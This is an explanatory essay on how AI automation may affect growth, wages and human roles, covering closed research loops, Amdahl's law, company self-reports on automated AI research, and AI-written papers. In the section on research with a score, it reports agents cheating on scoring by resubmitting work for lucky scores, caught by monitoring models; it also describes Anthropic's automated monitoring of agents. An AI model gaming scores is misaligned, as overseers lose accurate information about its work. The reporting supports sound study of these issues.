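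Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. If automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950, average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at the present growth rate. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

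That exception also determines what happens to labour's share of income. If machines eventually do every task, the share falls to zero, as it does in Restrepo's model, but if a small fraction of tasks always needs people, it climbs towards 100%, because people then supply the only thing still scarce. In that case, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, the paths of growth and income look the same for the next 75 years in both cases, so a steady labour market in the next decade would be weak evidence about whether machines will eventually do every task.

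Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the last is knowledge work in the usual sense, so an economy could badly need people while having little use for analysts.

Their estimates of past automation rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

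Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers over growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) sides with the optimists. It discusses a version of the paper whose fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. Conversable Economist expects modest effects for a decade or two, and points out that AI won't create more land and that organisations and politics can also be weak links. The historical record supports caution, since computing power per desk has grown about 100 million times since the early 1970s while American growth has stayed near 2% a year. But people still had to decide what those computers would compute. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses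 this as his example of a weak link, noting that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but a person must still choose which matrix. If machines make that choice too, past growth is a poor guide to future growth.

### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how wages change during that transition. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises over time.

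Wages then depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, which makes labour more plentiful relative to the need for it. Accumulating machines and other capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because there is more capital for them to complement. If automation gets too far ahead, people have to compete with machines for work that machines can already do, and wages fall to what it would cost to use a machine instead. This can happen even while some tasks still need people.

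Korinek and Suh simulate four automation scenarios. In the first, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be and machines take them over at a steady rate, so output and wages both keep rising much as they did over the past century. In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is about ten times faster than in the first, but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first and recover once capital has caught up with automation.

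Korinek and Suh's model shows wages collapsing, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group don't lose, mostly because the two start from different points. In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, wages start at the much higher level they reach when machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Under full automation, they fall to what people would earn if no machine did anything. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all. A present-day accountant's salary already reflects decades of work with computers, so it could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo's finding.

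Restrepo's model also allows for such falls. Wages adjust gradually when a shortage of compute limits automation, but if compute is plentiful and only a method is lacking, an occupation can lose its scarcity value as soon as someone finds one.

Policy can change how automation affects wages. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", which a society reserves for people although machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but it means forgoing a growing part of the output the economy could have had. In another variant, the supply of some natural resource, such as minerals, is fixed. Growth then stalls and wages collapse, so people lose their earnings without gaining abundance.

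### Employment, output and human input

The models deal with three questions that arguments about AGI often merge:

- Whom do employers hire, and at what wage?
- How much does the economy produce, and who receives it?
- What difference does human input make?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. In Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job and the economy can grow forever while each person's work matters less and less to total output. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, cognitive workers become unnecessary and output hardly rises. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly argues that economists should distinguish the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued human roles, since work also gives people status, skills and company. Her paper is conceptual and has no data on how often one loss happens without the other. A person can have both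 a job and a valued role, only the job, only the role, or neither, and all four cases can occur in a single workplace.

In a hospital where an AI system diagnoses patients and plans their treatment, a nurse might notice that a patient spits out his tablets as soon as the door closes. She has a role in his care as well as a job, because without her the system would classify the drug as ineffective and prescribe a stronger one.

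Suppose a hospital pays a doctor to approve every treatment plan because a regulation requires a signature. He has approved 4,000 plans without reading them or changing any, and reading them would not have improved them. He has a job but no role in the patients' treatment. If the regulator required a second signature, the hospital would have to hire another doctor like him. Employment would rise, but the hospital would not treat more patients or treat them differently.

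One of the patients is a violinist with a trapped nerve in her left arm. The system recommends an operation, which is the best way to end the pain but might leave her fingertips numb. She says she would rather live with some pain than lose the feeling in that hand, so the system plans physiotherapy instead. Her answer decides which outcome the treatment aims for, so she has a role in it, though not a paid job.

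A radiologist read scans at the hospital until an automated system took over. She has found no other work, and nobody asks for her opinion about anything the hospital does, so she has neither a job nor a role there.

None of this fixes anyone's income. The radiologist could be living on dividends, like the bicycle company's founder.

### What a basic income would settle

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Restrepo mentions a universal income as one way to share the gains from AGI, and public ownership of compute as another. In the bottom row of the table, 9,900 of the 10,000 units of output go to the owners of the machines. A 10% tax on that income would raise 990 units, almost ten times what all workers combined earn. Replacing wages becomes more affordable as labour's share falls, as long as governments can still tax the owners.

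Supporting displaced workers would be much harder in an economy where tasks that machines can't do hold back output. If automating all cognitive work raised output by 19%, the payments would have to come from an economy not much richer than today's. More people would still earn wages doing those tasks, but the former analysts might not be among them. The hardest case is an economy with a fixed supply of minerals, where wages collapse and there is little extra output to share.

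Even a generous basic income determines only who receives what the economy produces. The radiologist could receive more than her old salary, and the hospital would still have no reason to hire her or listen to her. The approver's signature would still change nothing if he received the payment on top of his wages. A basic income might have indirect effects, since people with a secure income can turn down bad jobs or spend more time on unpaid work that others rely on. But then their role comes from the unpaid work, which the income only gives them time to do.

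Conversely, giving people a role does not guarantee that they can meet their material needs. The violinist may have complete control over her treatment and still be unable to afford it.

### Wages as a measure of contribution

Economists have a good reply, which is that wages already measure the difference a person makes. In a competitive market, an employer pays about as much for an hour of work as the output that would be lost without it, which is close to what the removal test measures. On this view, the approver's job is hard to explain, because a hospital that paid people to do nothing would soon lose patients to a cheaper one.

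The hospital does get permission to operate in return for his salary. His wage measures what satisfying the regulation is worth, perhaps quite accurately, but it doesn't show that he improves anyone's treatment. That becomes clear only if we remove the regulation along with him.

The reply also holds only for one more or one fewer hour of work while everyone else keeps working. If one electrician retires, the loss may be roughly what the electrician earned. If all electricians stopped, the loss would be many times their combined wages, because nearly everything else depends on their work. Today's wages therefore understate how much people matter collectively. In Restrepo's economy, this gap largely disappears. If every worker in the bottom row of the table stopped, output would fall by 100 units, exactly the total of their wages. Wages would measure people's collective contribution to output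 better than they do now, and that contribution would be very small.

The accounts would still leave out the violinist's contribution. She isn't paid for saying which outcome matters to her, and since physiotherapy costs less than an operation, measured output may even fall although the treatment now suits her better. An economist could value the improvement by asking what she would have paid to avoid the operation, but the accounts would credit it to the hospital.

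## How a loop without human input works, and how close current systems are

The violinist makes a difference at one step of her treatment, when its goal has to be decided. To find the steps where people matter in knowledge work, we can follow a piece of work through a whole cycle and ask what would happen at each step if no person were involved.

A *closed loop* is a repeating cycle of work in which no step needs a person and each cycle's output feeds the next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Unlike a thermostat, which repeats the same task, a research department has to keep finding new questions.

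### The six steps of a cycle

The bicycle company's work on Portugal goes through six steps, and most research follows the same order.

| Step | What a person does now | What takes the person's place in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | The director asks whether to sell in Portugal | A standing instruction, such as "raise profits", from which a system derives questions |
| Gather facts | The analyst looks up prices and import rules and phones a distributor | Searches, sales records, sensors and messages that the system sends |
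| Produce an answer | The analyst writes the report | A model writes it |
| Check it | A colleague goes through the figures and the reasoning | A second model, an automatic test or a comparison with later results |
| Decide what to do | The director opens two shops | A system with authority to sign leases and spend money |
| Feed the result back | The director sees that the cargo model isn't selling and asks why | A record of results that the system reads before it chooses its next question |

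The model that replaces the analyst does the same work by writing the report, but the standing instruction that replaces the director only has the loop keep applying what somebody wrote, perhaps years earlier. The distributor in the second row doesn't work for the company, so if the system phones him, the loop has no employee in it but still depends on a person.

The last step turns the sequence into a loop. Without it, the company has a pipeline that produces one report and stops until someone starts it again. A loop can also include only some of the steps. If a system drafts the report, a second model criticises it, and the first revises it ten times before the director sees anything, writing and checking form a closed loop inside a larger cycle that still cannot continue without her.

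### Why speed pushes people out

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an office. If people account for a share h of a cycle's original length, and the machine steps become s times faster, then

overall gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Take a cycle that lasts ten hours, one of which is the director's.

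| Machine steps become | Cycle takes | Overall gain | Director's share of the time | Further gain from removing her hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | 10 hours | none | 10% | 1.1-fold |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3-fold | 53% | 2.1-fold |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2-fold | 92% | 12-fold |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 9.9-fold | 99% | 112-fold |

As long as she stays in the cycle, it cannot become more than ten times faster, however much the company spends on machines. The last column quantifies the incentive to remove her, which grows even though she works as fast as before.

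Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run into this problem itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human code review became the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, as The Decoder describes it, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 while people keep control of the direction. Under Amdahl's law, this is possible only if directing and reviewing take up no more than 1% of the original work. If they take up 10%, the 100 people can do the work of only 1,000.

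The share of work that machines can speed up may also be smaller than it looks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to answer for it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts execution at perhaps a third of the work. If he is right, even instantaneous coding would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. He argues that AI isn't shortening the other two parts, and that they may even be growing, which he takes as a reason to expect people to stay. But by Amdahl's law, nearly all the time still to be saved is in those two parts, so companies have a motive to replace people there too.

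The company could keep the director but have her spend six minutes on each cycle instead of an hour, which at the 100-fold speed would raise the overall gain from 9 to 53. It could also run many cycles at once, so that the machines don't sit idle while she thinks. But if each decision still takes her an hour, she can handle only eight cycles a day, however many machines are running.

The pressure to remove people is weaker where results take a long time to arrive. The bicycle company waits six months for its shops' sales figures, and cutting one hour from that cycle shortens it by about 0.02%. Narayanan makes a similar point about medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. A company has far more to gain from removing people in software or AI research, where an experiment can finish in minutes.

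The calculation also assumes that her hour adds only delay. If she stops bad projects, removing her gives twelve times as many cycles but perhaps fewer good ones. The company would lose if the proportion of useful cycles fell below a twelfth of its previous level, or after a smaller drop if the bad cycles did damage. So speed explains why companies will want to close the loop, but whether they would lose by doing so depends on how well the machines perform alone.

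### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

AI research is the obvious place to look for closed loops, because the companies that build AI systems also use them. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index, based on its own figures, of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

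None of the measured work was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system identifies a problem, determines what needs doing, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. That comes close to the whole six-step cycle. In the work Claude leads, people still give the instruction and supervise the result.

The method has an obvious weakness in that a Claude model graded how independently Claude works. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then researched how the company carries out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Work records may also miss some of what people contribute,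 such as a lunch conversation that leads to a project being cancelled.

In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It judged that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The new index relies on records rather than a survey, so those criticisms don't directly apply, but nobody outside the company has yet published a check of the 26%. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

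The same publication shows that safety monitoring at Anthropic is almost entirely automated. In August, about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Automatic monitors examine every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, and staff also supervise their own agents.

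A high level of automation hasn't yet greatly increased speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. If so, the work still takes more than half as long as it used to, even though AI takes a large part in nine-tenths of it. Human review and waiting for training runs probably account for some of the remaining time.

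In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is also self-reported. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. The figure measures running time, so one agent running around the clock counts as three eight-hour workdays each day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

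OpenAI's data on interruptions are a better indication of how closed the loop is. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed one, because a researcher may step in to save ten minutes or out of habit. The figure also leaves out failed tasks. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who plans, because a two-word instruction such as "drop Portugal" can determine months of work. The company states more clearly that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

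### Papers that machines wrote

Both companies describe work that people start and supervise. Other researchers have tried removing people from every step between the request and the result, often by asking a system for a complete scientific paper.

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues built the AI Scientist, which covers most of the research cycle in one pass. It surveys the literature, generates hypotheses, discards those that aren't new, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and reviews it. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, and the reviewers accepted one. The accepted paper took about 15 hours to produce and, by Clune's estimate, cost $140.

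The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each had an independent 70% chance, at least one of three would be accepted 97% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence of quality. Clune himself called the papers "okay but not great", and their faults included invented references and duplicated figures. People set the general direction, with instructions such as "Come up with something interesting to study on how the AI learns", and chose where to submit the results. The experiment also used models that are now old. Another company, Intology, announced that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language technology, but people verified the results beforehand and dealt with the reviewers.

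By May 2026 the same kind of experiment needed no special system. Togelius (2026), in *Where we're at*, a message to two mailing lists for games researchers, describes using a single prompt to ask Claude Code for a paper on AI in games in the style of himself and a colleague. He told it to come up with the idea and not to interrupt him. About an hour later he had a paper. He found it boring and a little thin but could see no major errors, and thought it had a decent chance at three conferences in his field. He noted that anyone with a $20 monthly subscription could generate 100 papers before the next deadline.

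Togelius's colleagues disagreed about the result. Zuozhi Yang was impressed, given how little the prompt contained. But Matthew Guzdial, who replied within minutes after a quick look, called the related work section really poor and the results not significant. Peter Mawhorter sent a list of 18 faults, then revealed that he had invented many of them. The faults he stood by included conclusions that the paper's own figure contradicts, significance values that are nearly impossible given its table, and a reference to an article that doesn't exist. He included the invented faults to argue that, because all of them are plausible in machine-written research, anyone who submits such a paper has to check for every one. He expected that work to cancel most of the time saved.

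Amdahl's law illustrates his objection. If a careful check takes two days, 100 papers that a machine wrote in 100 hours need 200 working days of human checking. If Togelius skipped the checks, errors he had missed on his own reading would be published under his name. Running the prompt 100 times would make a closed loop only if each new paper built on the findings of earlier ones. In his experiment, the machine did everything between the prompt and the finished paper, while people set the field and style and judged the result.

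### Open research questions

Acceptance by a conference is an unreliable test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues cite those trials in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) and propose a different test, called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

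They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has drifted from the kind a model was built for. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and open access to the web. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

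Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to fail for lack of creativity and judgment. Nine of the eleven who answered also predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to their computing environment and hundreds of experiments. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.

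The loop failed mainly at the last of the six steps. The agents submitted their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left. A human researcher with a rejected draft and several days left would probably have tried a different approach.

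The process still involved people. The papers' authors formulated the questions, helped set the budgets and judged the output. During the runs, the team fixed a software fault, granted a 24-hour extension and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

The experiment is small, and the graders knew they were reading machine-written work. Some of the core team, including Narayanan, are also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon escape human control, a bias they disclose. The team repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The result describes the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for long, and the team plans further tests with stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.

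### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to ten known faults of language models, such as flattering the user or stating falsehoods under pressure. Existing tests measure each fault, so an agent can check within about an hour whether an idea worked.

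Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a ranking of what the others had tried, then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the outcome and posted the score for all five to read, and the next round began. Sharing results helped in a trial on flattery, where the agents achieved 23% of the possible improvement with sharing and 17% without it, though the researchers ran each version only once.

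For all ten faults, the best method also improved the trained model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

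A second comparison comes closer to the removal test. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so removing the person who sets the initial direction made no visible difference on these problems. But people had still chosen the ten faults, selected the tests, set the rules and fixed the budgets, and nobody tried removing them from those tasks. The choice of tests mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single test did not carry over to others. The researchers describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what they find.

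In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 helped train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. This work is a small part of what a system would have to do to build its successor, and the audit covers only faults that people already know about.

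Agents trying to raise a score may also cheat. Monitoring models detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same work hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating, but the count includes only what the monitors detected. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that honest research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot, which would be harder to catch than cheating. They expect such errors on tasks where no test can settle whether an answer is right.

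Since the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, the difference probably lies mostly in the tasks, although the two studies also set different standards for success. A similar gap appears elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in 2024, AI systems given the code and data from published papers could reproduce the results about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had practically mastered that test. There too, a program can check whether the numbers match. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets. The targets had been chosen in advance, and laboratory tests checked whether the proteins bound to them.

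### Whole office projects

Office work has fewer automatic scores than AI research. A program either runs or crashes, but the bicycle company's system gets no comparable signal if its report on Portugal addresses the wrong question. Agents can still complete some projects on their own. Kirgis and colleagues recall an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 autonomously built and shipped an iPhone app, though the researchers had made the decision to create one.

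Standard AI measurements are also starting to include tests of ordinary business processes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has added AutomationBench-AA, a version of a workflow test from the software company Zapier, to its main index. It keeps the test questions private so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A high score would show that a system can carry out workflows someone has specified, but not that it could decide which workflows a company needs or notice that one had stopped being useful.

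Agents can also be unreliable in ways that average scores don't show. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. His team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose greatly in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or fit for high-stakes work, but not all three at once.

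Reliability matters more in a closed loop than in a single task, because each step depends on the ones before it. If each step in the six-step cycle succeeds 95% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a whole cycle succeeds 74% of the time and ten cycles in a row only 5% of the time. At 99% per step, ten cycles succeed 55% of the time. A loop can do better if later facts expose earlier mistakes. Six months of the bicycle company's sales data would show that nobody in Lisbon wants the cargo model, but not that Norway would have been the better market, because the company has no shops there.

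## Setting goals and supplying information

The bicycle company's sales in Lisbon also can't show whether it should prefer a small, safe profit to a large, risky one. To choose its next question well, a closed loop needs facts about places it has no data on and some indication of which outcomes are preferred. People supply both today, and several arguments for a lasting human role depend on the claim that only people can.

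### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction is using information we have to produce information we don't, such as the chance that a new shop will make money. Judgment is working out how much each possible outcome matters. In their example, knowing the likelihood of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella.

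In the notation of decision theory, a person chooses the action with the highest

expected payoff = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value to the person)

Decisions combine probabilities from prediction with values from judgment. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats finding those values as work that takes time and effort, whereas textbooks usually take them as given.

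Suppose a system forecasts a 60% chance that two shops in Lisbon will earn €500,000 and a 40% chance that they will lose €400,000. The director cares equally about a euro lost and a euro gained. The retired founder lives on her dividends, so a euro lost matters twice as much to her as a euro gained.

| | Expected payoff of opening (thousands) | Choice | Would open if the chance of success were above |
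|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 400 = 140 | Open | 44% |
| Founder | 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 800 = −20 | Stay out | 62% |

Both accept the forecast and still choose differently, but only when the chance of success is between 44% and 62%. A better forecast would usually move that chance closer to zero or 100%, where they would agree, so better prediction can make this kind of judgment matter less. It can't reduce the need for judgment when people value the outcomes themselves differently. Even if the hospital's system could predict with certainty that an operation would end the violinist's pain and numb her fingertips, it would still need her to say whether the pain or the numbness bothers her more.

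Better forecasts also change which judgments are useful. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares a safe action with a risky one. Without a good forecast, people take the safe action, and only discovering a hidden advantage of the risky one could change their minds. With a good forecast, they take the risky action more often, and then only discovering a hidden drawback could stop them. If a company decides to open in Lisbon because of a forecast, another argument for Lisbon won't change the decision, but someone who notices that the landlord's reputation would embarrass the company still could.

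Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that judgment must stay human, because no machine at the time could work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. They also observe that people can build judgment into a machine beforehand. For example, the designers of a self-driving car have already weighed a scratched bumper against an injured cyclist, so a passenger doesn't have to. They speculate that machines will handle common situations, where people know the best action, and the rarest ones, where nobody can do better than a fixed default. People would then judge the cases in between, until someone had studied enough of those judgments to program them too.

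### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Narayanan draws a similar boundary by dividing work into deciding, executing and delivering. He extends this division from software to most knowledge work, and expects machines to take over execution because a program can often check the result. *What will be left for us to work on?* compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships. Rowers steered as they rowed, but once engines moved the ship, steering and navigation became specialised jobs. He expects human effort to shift in the same way towards choosing goals and evaluating what machines produce.

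Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case in more detail in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay from June 2026. Before anyone can write a program, somebody has to decide what it should do, which means weighing users' needs, market signals, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. Engineers learn early that this takes surprisingly long and that rushing it causes trouble later. The essay draws on the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago that clumsy tools cause only some of the difficulty of software. The rest comes from working out what correct behaviour would be, and better tools don't remove that difficulty.

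As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code evidently limited releases. It may have been deciding what to build, but testing or a lack of demand would have had the same effect.

Musslick and colleagues note that choosing a research question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements, which are often subjective and hard for a machine to obtain in a usable form. Some scientific goals are also hard to state as a precise objective. For instance, two models may explain the same data, and choosing between them can be a matter of personal preference. AI can search the literature for gaps, but whether a gap is worth filling depends on society's needs, which change.

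People often can't specify a task in advance but know a good result when they see it. A director may be unable to describe the shop she wants, yet reject nine designs and accept the tenth. A system that can easily produce many designs can work from her reactions instead of a description. Reacting to designs is a much smaller role than writing a specification, and it leaves no work for the people who used to write one for her.

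Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving up to harder decisions. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and the decision no longer gives it an advantage. People then concentrate on the next level up, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. As with Togelius's prediction that people will always find new work, this protects people only if machines are slow to learn the next level. They also argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable, which depends on authority rather than ability.

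### Wanting as work

The computer scientist David Bau expects people's future work to consist largely of wanting things well. In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), he divides this into understanding what a choice implies, specifying what one wants and recognising whether one got it. A four-year-old who eats a whole bag of candy wants the taste but not the stomach ache that follows. A traveller who asks only for the cheapest way to get from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow has not ruled out being cut up and sent by overnight parcel. Recognition matters most when there is too much to specify. When Bau had AI write his code, he could manage about twenty times as much complexity with the same effort. This was far more than he could plan for in advance, so he had to notice mistakes afterwards.

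Bau calls these the jobs of the future, but a machine could become good at all of them. It could work out the consequences of a trip, ask whether the traveller would like a seat, and compare the outcome with the request. Bau accepts that AI will get better at guessing people's goals. His deeper argument is about whose wants count. A houseplant in a sense wants light, since it grows towards the sun, but nobody consults it about urban planning. This is because the plant has no *normative authority*, meaning that its wants place no demands on anyone, and not because it is bad at identifying goals. Bau thinks AI also lacks this authority and will continue to lack it, however capable it becomes.

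Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, replied that he is himself a plant growing towards the sun. He doubted that everybody has the rich inner process of wanting that Bau seemed to describe, and thought something much simpler might produce the same behaviour. Bau answered that he meant stakes, not inner experience. He argued that people live with the results of their choices, can be harmed and leave the world to their children, while an AI has nothing to lose. Another commenter, Andy Trattner, objected that a developer could easily give an AI something to lose by making its operation depend on a bank balance.

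Trattner's arrangement would make a system behave as if it had stakes, but that wouldn't show that running out of money would harm it. Having something at stake also seems a better guide to whose interests a decision should serve than to who should make it. For example, a trustee may decide how to invest a child's inheritance without gaining or losing anything, while the child, who has a great deal at stake, has no say.

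Bau's two arguments therefore support different conclusions. The skills of wanting might provide jobs, but only while people are better at those skills than machines. People could keep normative authority however good machines become, but it doesn't provide an income, as the violinist's case shows.

### When a system predicts what people want

The most direct challenge to a human role in setting goals is that a system could predict people's preferences well enough to set the goals itself. Agrawal and colleagues grant much of this in the conclusion of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example to learn from. With enough examples, it may infer when such costs arise, and its predictions may then replace the person's judgment. If the system learns that the director always asks about a country's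 import rules after a change of government there, it can start the report before she asks.

The economists see three obstacles to machines learning human judgment. Workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Rare events, such as presidential elections, provide few examples to learn from. Some people refuse to share their information. These obstacles limit how much data a machine can collect, so they hinder the automation of unusual decisions much more than routine ones. They would matter less if machines learned to generalise from fewer examples. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that human judgment is itself biased, so replacing it may sometimes improve decisions.

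If the prediction were always right, the director would fail the removal test as a chooser, since the system would study the same markets without her. The company would still need her as the source of the preferences the system predicts. If the system never consulted her again, it would eventually be acting on preferences that were several years old, and she might have lost interest in growth since then. Some preferences also don't exist until somebody has to choose. The violinist may never have considered what she would give up to keep the feeling in her fingertips, so her records might contain nothing that would help predict her answer.

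Predicting someone's choice also doesn't confer the right to make it. A neighbour may know for certain that you would accept €300,000 for your house, but he has no right to sell it for you. If he did sell it, you could still object, even though you would have made the same choice. The violinist could likewise object if a system correctly predicted her refusal and cancelled her operation without telling her. An accurate prediction is evidence of her wishes, but the right to act on them has to come from her or from some rule about who may decide for whom.

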